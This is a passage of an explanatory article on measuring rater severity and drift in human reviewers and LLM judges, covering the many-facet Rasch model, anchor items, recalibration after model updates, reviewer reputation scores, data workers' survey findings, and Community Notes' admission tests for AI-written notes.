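Two reviewers can be equally good at telling good outputs from bad ones but block very different numbers of outputs because one is more severe. Greater severity raises a reviewer's sensitivity and lowers their specificity. Dawid–Skene estimates both rates but doesn't separate severity from skill. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989 and is common in research on exam marking, estimates severity as a separate parameter.

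### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts which of two neighbouring ratings a rater will choose, such as a 4 or a 3:

log odds of the higher rating = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

- **Output quality** is how good the output is, whoever rates it.
- **Criterion difficulty** is how hard it is to get a high rating on a particular criterion. Most chatbot replies may do well on politeness and worse on completeness.
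- **Rater severity** is how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings.
- **Category threshold** is how hard it is to reach that rating from the one below. The step from 4 to 5 may be harder than the step from 2 to 3. A pass-or-flag verdict has only one step.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are zero. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of a pass are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 82%. For a strict rater with a severity of +0.5, they are 0.5, or 62%. The difference between the two raters is largest for borderline outputs:

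| Output quality | Chance of a pass, severity −0.5 | Chance of a pass, severity +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% |

Comparing two raters' severity doesn't require knowing how good the outputs are. If both read the same output, its quality affects their log odds of passing it equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. With pass-or-flag verdicts, only the disagreements matter. Suppose A and B disagree on 41 outputs, of which A passed 30 and B passed 11. B is then stricter by about log(30/11) = 1.0 in log odds. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

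The comparison fails if the raters share no outputs. If A passes 90% of Monday's outputs and B passes 70% of Tuesday's, B may be stricter or Tuesday's outputs may be worse. Adding one unit to B's severity and one unit to the quality of everything B read would leave every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell which is true from the verdicts alone. Random assignment helps because it makes the two sets of outputs equally good on average. Raters can also be linked indirectly. If A and B each share some outputs with C, all three are on one scale.

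Some operations can collect only one rating per output, so they need a common set of outputs to compare raters. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) addresses this problem for AP English Literature, an American high-school exam. A panel of experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores, and the exam's readers then scored copies of them during ordinary marking.

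### Nine LLMs on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare nine LLMs with people. Their scale came from 11,143 people who rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values fitted to people's ratings, then estimated the LLMs' severities from 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

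In this study, a higher rating means a more hateful comment, so a rater with lower severity tends to rate comments as more hateful. All nine LLMs had lower severities than the median person, ranging from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-5.4 had an even chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings, Llama would choose it about 75% of the time.

A single severity figure can hide large differences between questions. The LLMs were especially likely to rate a comment as hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to rate it as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. For example, 65.2% of people rated an abusive comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising, compared with 22.2% of the LLM ratings.

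Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine LLMs became significantly less likely to flag content. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful rating fell by almost half. A severity estimate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, so an organisation that rewrites the prompt needs to measure severity again.

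The category thresholds revealed a problem that agreement figures can miss. On a working scale, each step up should be harder than the one before. Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of −1 and +1. An output whose quality exactly offsets the difficulty and severity gets the middle rating 58% of the time. If the thresholds are reversed, it gets the middle rating only 16% of the time, and the middle rating is not the most likely one at any level of quality, so a rater who appears to use three ratings is mostly using two.

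The LLMs' thresholds were out of order in this way for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, though their agreement on violence was still fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. People had trouble with these scales too, and the dataset's creators had already merged the five possible answers on genocide into two because people's thresholds didn't work properly. Merging neighbouring ratings is the usual repair, and it loses little information if nobody was using the distinction consistently.

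### Forms of drift

A rater's standard can also change over time. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, studied changes in severity, in how much a rater uses the middle of the scale, and in accuracy through practice or fatigue. In simulated ratings, their Rasch methods helped detect the first two, particularly when the change was at least moderate. For practice and fatigue, the chance of detection exceeded 50% only when the effect was very large. One likely reason is that a tired reviewer makes more mistakes in both directions, so the average rating hardly moves.

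A rater's average can also stay the same while their use of the scale changes. A rater who gave equal numbers of 1s, 3s and 5s in January and only 3s in June has the same average in both months. Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, found that a test of average scores had little power to detect changes that balanced out in this way. A test that compared the whole distribution of scores detected them well, and it also detected almost all the changes that the test of averages did.

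Drift can make raters more alike. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated essay raters' severities in five successive periods and found that the raters moved towards the group's average. Such movement normally increases agreement. If the whole group becomes more lenient at the same rate, comparing its members with one another won't reveal the drift.

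### Estimating severity in each period

To track drift, analysts estimate each rater's severity separately for each period, such as a week, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. But splitting 400 verdicts into eight weeks leaves only 50 a week, which makes each estimate nearly three times as uncertain as one from the whole record, so even a rater whose severity is constant will appear to drift.

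The basic version estimates each week as if the rater's earlier severity were irrelevant. A Markov version assumes that severity usually changes gradually, so each week's value is likely to be close to the previous one:

severity this week ~ Normal(severity last week, σ)

The standard deviation σ describes how much a rater tends to drift, and the model estimates it along with the severities. Suppose a rater's severity was 0.2 last week, and this week's verdicts alone suggest 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4. If last week's figure is exact, the weight on the new evidence is σ² / (σ² + 0.4²). For a steady rater with a σ of 0.2, the weight is 20% and the estimate rises only to 0.32. For an erratic rater with a σ of 0.8, the weight is 80% and the estimate rises to 0.68. With ten times as many verdicts this week, the steady rater's estimate would rise to 0.63, because σ matters less when there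 is more data.

This helps most when each rater gives few verdicts per period. But it can be slow to reflect a sudden change, such as one caused by new instructions, because the model at first treats much of the jump as noise. If the organisation knows the date of the change, it would do better to start a new series on that date.

### How much drift matters

Drift has ranged from negligible to large enough to affect exam results. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) describes three earlier studies of clinical exams, in which candidates move between stations and an examiner scores them at each. In one, scores rose by 0.88% per station, so a candidate scored 8.8% higher at a station taken at the end of the exam than at the start. In another, the last group scored 3.27% lower than the first. The third found no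 general drift, but scores fell at one of 12 stations, possibly because of a single examiner.

Rater drift hardly affected students' results in school tests marked on a much larger scale. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by the company's own staff on a test used in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Raters scored responses that experts had also marked, mixed in with the others. Over time, mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher, and essay scoring became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points, or under a quarter of one percent.

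Drift in rater severity can partly cancel out in a student's total score, because the total combines many answers, some marked more harshly and others more leniently. But a single reviewer's verdict usually decides whether a chatbot reply is released. A reviewer whose severity drifts could therefore release replies they would have blocked in another month, even if the monthly average barely changes.

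The three clinical studies couldn't show whether the examiners or the candidates had changed, and ordinary review records have the same weakness.

### Anchor items

Suppose one reviewer in the running example blocked 44% of flagged outputs in January and 50% in June. The reviewer may have become half a unit more severe, which would raise their sensitivity from 80% to 87% and lower their specificity from 90% to 85%. Or the outputs may have got worse, with defects rising from 49% to 57% of those flagged.

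Anchor items can separate the two explanations. The organisation keeps a set of outputs from January and mixes them, unmarked, into the reviewer's work in June. The anchors haven't changed, so a change in the verdicts on them must come from the reviewer:

| Block rate | January | June, if the reviewer is stricter | June, if the outputs are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flagged outputs | 44% | 50% | 50% |
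| The same anchor items | 44% | 50% | 44% |

Anchors need no answer key, because the organisation compares the reviewer's verdicts with the same reviewer's earlier ones. They take less work to prepare than known-answer items, but they can't show whether the reviewer's earlier standard was right.

There also have to be many anchors. If the reviewer's severity rose by half a unit and their errors in the two months were independent, then out of 100 anchors they would block about 16 that they had passed in January and pass about 9 that they had blocked. But a reviewer who changed 25 verdicts with no change in severity would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the change would take about 500 anchors. Ten reviewers could judge 50 each, but the results would show only whether the group's severity had changed, not which members' had. An organisation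 that uses graded scores would need fewer anchors, because a score carries more information than a pass or a block.

Yeates and colleagues found drift in a medical school exam by having examiners score videos of student performances in between the live students. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the same videos averaged 19.9 when they came early and 18.6 when they came late. This drift did not show up in an analysis of all the scores from the exam, most of which were for live students.

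The examiners could tell a video from a live student, so these anchors weren't blind. Text outputs are easier to disguise, though reviewers may still remember an unusual one and repeat their old verdict, which would hide drift. Rotating the anchors reduces this problem. The same study found no contrast effects, in which examiners mark a performance down because the previous ones were good, although earlier experiments had found sizeable ones. Showing anchors in random order is still an easy precaution.

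The choice of anchors can make a reviewer's standard appear to drift when it hasn't. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample in which 5% of outputs are defective, and most of the outputs they block are good ones blocked by mistake. To represent both decisions well, the organisation picks 100 outputs that the reviewer blocked and 100 that they passed. If the reviewer reads these again with the same standard and independent errors, they would block only about 42 of the 200, down from 100, and would seem to have become far more lenient. If the organisation instead picked 200 outputs at random, the reviewer would block about 27 on each reading.

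Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated the detection of drift from rescored old responses under 78,750 combinations of conditions. When the old responses included equal numbers at each score, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms. It worked properly when the mix of scores matched the original distribution. For organisations that need extra examples of a rare score, they recommend having raters score some responses twice at the outset. Analysts later compare the new scores with those second scores, separately for each original score. This method kept false alarms at around 2% however the responses were chosen. They note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

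A few trusted reviewers could also connect two periods if their standards don't change. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* treats changes in their standards as a real risk and adds random shifts to some of the shared raters in its simulations. Fixed outputs are a safer link, although they can go out of date. A reply about a drug dose that was correct in January may be wrong in June if the guideline has changed, and a reviewer who then blocks it hasn't drifted.

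### When the model behind a judge changes

An LLM judge's scoring standard can change suddenly when the company that runs it updates the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured such changes in a preregistered study of essay scoring. Twelve LLM judges from four companies scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English.

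The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. But every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so an organisation choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but by a measure that allows for this, the judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

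All five of the model changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity by more than chance would explain:

| Old model | New model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

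The direction of the shift was unpredictable even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. The second update would have made a class of students appear to get 133 points worse when their writing hadn't changed. Yet the judge's correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one online platform, so some of each shift could come from how the platform ran the model.

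Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity without affecting agreement with people, measured by a weighted form of kappa, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. An organisation that tracks kappa therefore has some chance of noticing an update. Rescoring a fixed set of essays is more informative because it also shows the size and direction of the shift. With 20 essays, this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift required about 100. These samples are far smaller than the 500 anchors in the example above because most of the shifts were large and each essay had a detailed score averaged over three runs.

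LLM judges are easier to monitor than people in one respect. A judge without access to its earlier verdicts can't remember an anchor, so an organisation can run the same anchors every week. But the organisation may be unable to compare an old judge with a new one if the old one becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before the model had scored the English essays.

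### Correcting for drift

Retraining is the most direct remedy for human reviewers, because it aims to change their future verdicts, but there is little evidence that it works. In Hoskens and Wilson's study, team leaders received reports of drift and passed the feedback on to their raters, but the planned test of this feedback failed, so the study provides no good evidence that it helped. An organisation that retrains its reviewers should run the anchors again afterwards to check whether the old standard has returned.

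An organisation can't retrain a hosted LLM judge in the same way, but it can recalibrate the judge's scores against human ones. Sunkavalli tried this on essays held back from the calibration:

| Calibration | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference, from 100 essays | 160 |
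| Fit a straight line, from 100 essays | 154 |

The first ten essays provided most of the benefit, but most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better. Recalibrating for each version removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, though any single calibration could be off by about 13 points. Recalibration helps most with comparisons between large groups.

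Even after calibration, Nova Lite made the wrong pass/fail decision on about a quarter of the essays. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Subtracting the average difference between its scores and the human scores cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors, which may explain some of these disagreements.

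A single correction also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. In two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. An organisation can't borrow a correction from another task either. Changing from five separate scores to one overall score shifted some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, even on the same essays.

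Statistical adjustment can correct the defect rate reported by human reviewers without changing anyone's behaviour. In the anchor example, the stricter reviewer blocked 50% of flagged outputs in June. The formula that corrects an automated check's defect rate also works here. With the January error rates, it gives a defect rate of 57%. With the June rates (a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 85%), it gives the true rate of 49%.

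But adjustment can increase the error when the drift is small and the estimate is imprecise. If a reviewer has drifted by 0.2 units and the estimate has a standard error of 0.35, the expected squared error is 0.04 without a correction and 0.12 with one. The Markov version of the model reduces this risk by keeping uncertain estimates close to earlier ones. Adjusting for severity also doesn't help a tired reviewer, who needs a break or a smaller workload.

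These remedies don't recall outputs that a lenient reviewer has already released. If the reviewer in the example had become half a unit more lenient instead, their sensitivity would have fallen to 71%, and they would have cleared about 131 of the 450 flagged defects rather than 90. A second reviewer with the original error rates and independent errors could reread all 576 outputs that the first one cleared and catch about 105 of the 131 defects, while wrongly blocking about 45 good outputs. Rereading that many outputs is probably worthwhile for medical advice that patients can still act on. For a retail search assistant, correcting the statistics and fixing the standard for future work may be enough.

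Donoghue and Sgammato explain that when the scoring of a question has changed too much between two occasions, exam programmes sometimes treat it as a different question the second time, or drop it. The equivalent for an LLM judge is to treat each new version as a new rater with no record. The organisation can run both versions on the same outputs while the old one is still available, and set the new version's threshold from human verdicts before using it for any decisions.

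## Turning a rater's record into a reputation score

The simplest reputation score is the share of a rater's verdicts that were right, but it treats short and long records alike. A newcomer with 4 right out of 4 would score 100% and outrank a veteran with 180 out of 200. The beta reputation model, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed in *The Beta Reputation System* for online trading, avoids this by adding some imaginary verdicts, called a prior, to every record:

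score = (right verdicts + prior right) / (all verdicts + prior right + prior wrong)

An organisation whose reviewers are right about 80% of the time might use a prior worth 8 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones. The newcomer then scores 12/14 = 0.86 and the veteran scores 188/210 = 0.90.

The newcomer's score is much less certain than the veteran's. The model gives a probability for every possible value of a rater's true accuracy (the beta distribution in its name), and the standard deviation is 9 percentage points for the newcomer and 2 for the veteran. There is still about a 40% chance that the newcomer is more accurate. An organisation should therefore keep the counts as well as the score.

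The size of the prior should reflect how much reviewers differ in accuracy. A prior of 8 and 2 implies that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points. If the real standard deviation is 5 points, the matching prior is worth about 63 verdicts, and four right answers would raise a newcomer's score only from 0.80 to 0.81.

Each reviewer also needs separate counts for defective and acceptable outputs. With a single score based on a random sample, someone who passed everything unread would score 95%, higher than the 89.5% scored by the reviewers in the running example. Jøsang and Ismail also give some feedback more weight, so a missed dosage error could count as five ordinary mistakes.

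### Forgetting old verdicts

A score based on a long record falls slowly when the rater's work gets worse. The usual remedy is to multiply the old counts by a number slightly below one, called the forgetting factor, whenever a new verdict arrives. With a factor of 0.98, a verdict's weight falls from 1 to 0.98 after one more verdict and to 0.36 after 50 more. The weights of all past verdicts add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so even a very long record counts for no more than 50 new verdicts. The organisation needs to store only two running totals.

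Suppose the veteran's accuracy suddenly drops from 90% to 70%. If the prior stays fixed, the expected scores are:

| | No forgetting | Factor of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the drop | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Score 50 verdicts later | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Verdicts until the score falls below 0.80 | 200 | 34 |

But forgetting also makes the score noisier. A reviewer with a constant accuracy of 85% would score below 0.80 about 8% of the time by chance. Without forgetting, this would almost never happen after 1,000 verdicts.

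ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give a more extreme example. With a factor of 0.5 and a prior of one success and one failure, five successes followed by one failure produce a score of about 0.50, compared with 0.75 without forgetting. If a rater's accuracy never changes, forgetting discards evidence with no benefit. The paper cites a rule that sets the factor at 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of observations over which behaviour is likely to stay stable, but notes that nobody had shown how to estimate m.

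The memory also covers only verdicts that the organisation has checked. If the organisation checks one in 20, a memory of 50 checked verdicts spans 1,000 verdicts in total, which could be several months' work.

### Deciding which verdicts were right

The counts depend on what the organisation compares each verdict with. It has three main yardsticks:

| Yardstick | Main cost | Behaviour it rewards |
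|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Preparing and replacing the items, plus raters' time on them | Care on every output, if raters can't recognise the items |
| An expert's later ruling | Expert time for each verdict checked | Judging as the expert would, mistakes included |
| The group's verdict | Several verdicts on each output | Predicting what the others will decide |

Test items with known answers work best when they look like ordinary outputs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models an annotator who gets a bonus for passing a test on such items and decides how hard to work with that bonus in mind. In ordinary statistical testing, errors shrink exponentially as the number of items, n, grows. The paper proves that with a strategic annotator they shrink only at a rate of 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 items to 400 cuts the error by little more than half.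 In its experiments, well-chosen known-answer items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to pick a particular option.

Expert rulings can cover ordinary work, including hard cases, but they take a lot of time. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of verdicts on whether AI agents completed computer tasks, three annotators judged each case and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. Annotation, expert rulings and rechecking took about 800 hours. The annotators had to write down their reasons, which discouraged snap judgments and let the researchers assess the reasoning behind each verdict.

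Sending only the disagreements to experts saves money, but scores based on those cases alone are misleading. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they disagree on 27% of pass-or-flag verdicts, and each rater is right in only 63% of those disagreements. To estimate a rater's overall accuracy, the organisation also needs expert rulings on a sample of the unanimous cases.

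Where several people already judge each output, the cheapest way to score a rater is to compare their ratings with the group's. *CMHG* (2025), a dataset of headlines in minority languages of China, paid annotators 0.25 yuan for a rating on the same side of the scale as the majority's, and another 0.25 if it was also within 1.5 points of the average. It discarded ratings more than two points from the majority's. These rules catch careless work, but they also penalise someone who notices a problem that most others miss. According to *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people assess one another, participants who expect a biased consensus may bias their own reports to match it.

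Paying reviewers for agreement can reward them for not reading, since two reviewers who approve everything always agree. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to avoid this. Some versions also have each person predict what the others will report, and set the payments so that honesty earns the most if everyone else is honest.

That condition is a serious weakness. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) notes that these rules always allow other stable outcomes in which the reports contain no information, and argues that occasional checks against the truth work better without peer prediction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) cites extensive research showing that people can game the original version and earn more by colluding. People also may not respond as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope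 and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which participants told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments.

For most organisations, the best basis for a score seems to be a modest set of known answers plus expert rulings on randomly chosen work. The group's verdict is more useful for choosing which cases an expert should look at.

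### Crowdsensus at Google Maps

Crowdsensus was an early system that estimated facts and reputations together. Its developers built it at Google in 2009 to process users' corrections to business listings on Google Maps, and describe it in *Reputation Systems For Open Collaboration*. Checking a listing could mean sending someone to the address, so the method assumed that a correct answer existed but did not require anyone to look it up. It alternated between two estimates, much as Dawid–Skene does. The first was the probability that a reported value, such as a phone number, was correct, given who had reported it. The second was each user's truthfulness, the probability that what they reported was correct. Repeating the two steps let evidence about a user from one listing affect the estimates for other listings.

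The developers tested a simple version on simulated data with 100 users, 1,000 details and ten possible values for each detail. Taking reputation into account cut the share of wrong answers from 7.9% to 2.8% with ten reports per detail, and from 22% to 12.6% with five. In both cases, the estimated truthfulness of users had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the real values.

These conditions were favourable. The simulated users' accuracy ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, so there were very good users to find and very bad ones to discount. A team of trained reviewers would differ much less. The simulated users also made errors independently, whereas real users often copied a phone number from the same coupon or website. The developers found that standard methods therefore worked poorly on the real data, so they wrote new ones that allowed for shared sources. They also used different methods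 for different details because, for example, two map positions can be nearly the same, while two phone numbers either match or don't.

### Using scores to weight verdicts and assign work

Once an organisation has scores, it can use them to weight raters' verdicts. The log-odds weights described earlier are the natural choice when accuracy is well known, but they can give a few people most of the influence. If future scores are measured against the weighted verdict, those people increasingly decide what counts as right. WikiTrust, a reputation system for Wikipedia by some of the same developers, limits this by making an editor's influence proportional to log(1 + reputation). An editor with a reputation of 1,000 therefore has about three times the influence of one with 10, rather than 100 times.

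Raters' weights can also shape an AI model during training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to people whose preferences change with time, wording or the order of the options. The weight could be based on the average of these consistency measures or on the lowest. Someone who scores 0.9 on three measures and 0.4 on the fourth would get 0.78 using the average and 0.4 using the lowest. Unlike scoring raters by their agreement with the group, scoring them by consistency doesn't penalise a stable minority view, but it gives full marks to someone who always prefers the longer answer.

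Inaccurate reputation scores do less harm when they are used to assign work than when they are used to combine raters' answers. Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems*, found that even very inaccurate estimates of reputation greatly improved results when they guided the assignment of tasks. A decision rule that used the same estimates to combine workers' answers quickly got worse as the estimates became less accurate. An organisation with short records could therefore use scores only to assign work, and leave verdicts unweighted until it has more data.

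Assigning harder work to better reviewers makes their scores fall, however. In this invented example, A is better than B on both kinds of output but gets most of the hard ones:

| Reviewer | Accuracy on easy outputs | Accuracy on hard outputs | Share of hard outputs | Raw score | Score on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 82.5% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 10% | 87% | 75% |

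The same thing happens when reviewers choose their own work, because those who pick easy outputs look better. The last column shows the simplest difficulty adjustment, which scores everyone as if they had judged the same mix of easy and hard outputs. It uses all of a reviewer's checked verdicts, but it works only if the organisation can tell which outputs are hard. Random assignment doesn't require this. The organisation could assign a tenth of the work at random and compare reviewers on that part alone. A reviewer with 400 checked verdicts would then have only 40 that counted, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. It makes sense to adjust for difficulty routinely and use the random part to test the adjustment.

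### Using scores to control access and pay

Excluding raters with low scores can make scoring errors permanent. If a good rater gets a low score through bad luck, exclusion prevents them from producing the verdicts that would correct it. Later verdicts will correct a poor rater's lucky high score, because that rater keeps working.

Suppose an organisation uses the prior of 8 and 2 and excludes anyone whose score falls below 0.75. A newcomer whose first verdict is wrong scores 8/11 = 0.73 and is excluded immediately. About 18% of reviewers with a true accuracy of 90% would be excluded at some point, more than half of them after their first verdict. If the organisation waited for 20 verdicts before applying the rule, it would exclude only about 2% of these accurate reviewers. At the twentieth verdict, it would still exclude 87% of reviewers with a true accuracy of 60%.

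Another remedy is to keep paying suspended reviewers to judge outputs on which someone else makes the final decision, so that they can recover their scores without putting anyone at risk. This also helps the organisation test the scores. WikiTrust's designers tested their system by checking whether an author's reputation predicted the quality of later edits. An organisation can similarly compare this month's scores with next month's results on outputs whose correct answers are known, but it can't do this for reviewers it has already removed.

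When pay depends on scores, raters have a reason to work on whatever raises their scores. If it also depends on speed, they have a reason to avoid slow, difficult outputs, which makes their scores look better and leaves those outputs to others. In a 2025 survey of American data workers, 69% had to meet average times for their tasks. More than half of these said the times were often too short for accurate work, and over 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks for this reason.

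### What data workers say about their scores

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity carried out that survey and published it as *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They surveyed 160 people who train, test and moderate AI systems, mostly for contractors, and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Some 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to take part.

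In interviews, workers describe how opaque scores work in practice. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work, lost access for three months over an unexplained violation of community guidelines. Support replied with what looked like a template, and the worker regained access only after a manager stepped in. A worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, described having to meet a 97% accuracy target using instructions that didn't cover many of the AI responses. Even with perfect instructions, a rater who is right 98% of the time would miss that target in about a quarter of 50-verdict samples.

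Operators have reasons to keep scores secret. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that platforms explain little about suspensions "in order to prevent scammers". Secrecy also protects the known-answer items. Hidden scores can use any available data and more complicated methods, as Crowdsensus did, because outsiders don't have to follow the calculation. But a hidden score can't encourage better work, and the Crowdsensus developers warn that users consider systems they don't understand arbitrary or unfair. Wikipedia contributors wanted to know exactly how WikiTrust measured their edits, even though it displayed no user scores.

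Most of the secrecy isn't needed to protect the test. An organisation can publish the formula, the standard and the threshold, and tell a reviewer that they missed three of 20 known defects, without identifying the items still in use. It can use retired items to show reviewers what they got wrong.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (EUR-Lex) covers people who work through digital labour platforms, which probably includes many freelance raters but not a hospital's own doctors. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions and how much each one matters. A human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline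 to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026).

### Newcomers, new identities and appeals

The prior of 8 and 2 gives newcomers a score of 0.80 before they have any record, which is fair if the organisation knows who they are. If people can easily open new accounts, a reviewer whose score has fallen to 0.70 can return to 0.80 by opening another. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody changes identity and leave the problem unsolved. The Crowdsensus developers conclude that where identities are weak, newcomers have to start with a score as low as that of the worst users.

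A low starting score is hard on good newcomers. With a prior of 2 right and 8 wrong, someone who is right 90% of the time would need about 60 checked verdicts to reach 0.80. Until then, the score would underestimate their ability, and the organisation would be wasting some of its best reviewers. In WikiTrust's tests, many authors with low reputations were novices making good edits.

Qualification tests are quicker, but they can shift the cost to workers. In the data workers' survey, 53% said they received no pay for time spent on these tests. Identity checks let honest newcomers start higher and make it harder to run several accounts, but they require personal data. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, partly over repeated identity checks, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*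 (2026). Scale says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

The EU directive helps somewhat by giving workers the right to take their ratings to another platform. The new platform would still need to interpret a transferred score carefully, because 0.90 on easy work scored against the majority isn't comparable with 0.90 on hard work scored by experts. It could treat the score as a slightly better prior, then rely more on the person's record there as it grows.

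Appeals also matter most to people with short records. If the organisation wrongly marks one of the newcomer's four verdicts as a mistake, the score drops from 0.86 to 0.79, and the newcomer needs seven right verdicts in a row to recover. The same error would lower the veteran's score by less than 0.005. One Outlier worker, a business specialist whose answer a non-specialist had marked down, said managers often avoided proper appeals by calling the work "a numbers game" and advising people to raise their averages. The veteran might be able to tolerate that advice, but a newcomer could lose access before their average recovers.

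Under the directive, a platform has two weeks to answer a request for review, in writing and with adequate reasons. A successful appeal may also reveal that a known answer was faulty or an expert was mistaken. Raters don't usually appeal against errors in their favour, so correcting only the record of the rater who appealed would favour people who complain. When an appeal overturns an answer, the organisation should rescore everyone who judged that output.

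## Community Notes: AI-written notes, automated filters and scored human raters

Community Notes combines automated checks, human raters and reputation scores, and X publishes the scoring code and the ratings. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. A note appears under a post only if enough contributors "from different points of view", as X puts it, rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but human ratings still determine which ones appear.

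Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how the system worked in June 2026. They run Community Notes for SpaceXAI and built its largest AI writer, so their results are worth comparing with outside studies.

A note has one of three statuses. Helpful notes appear publicly, Not Helpful notes don't, and all others stay at Needs More Ratings.

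### Admission tests and quotas

Outside developers can connect their own AI writers to the system. Raters see none of a writer's notes until its 50 most recent submissions pass three automated tests:

1. **Working links.** At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, so no more than two of the 50 can fail.
2. **Abuse.** A classifier must clear at least 98% of the notes, so it can flag only one as harassment or abuse.
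3. **ClaimOpinion.** This small language model predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 15 of the 50 notes must score above the weakest 20% of past Helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score as low as the weakest 5%.

None of these tests checks whether a note is true, and a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Few writers failed the tests. Of the 65 accounts that began admission, 13 never submitted the required 50 notes. Of the other 52, five failed the ClaimOpinion test and 47 passed, 32 of which went on to publish notes.

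The daily quota is a stricter control. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

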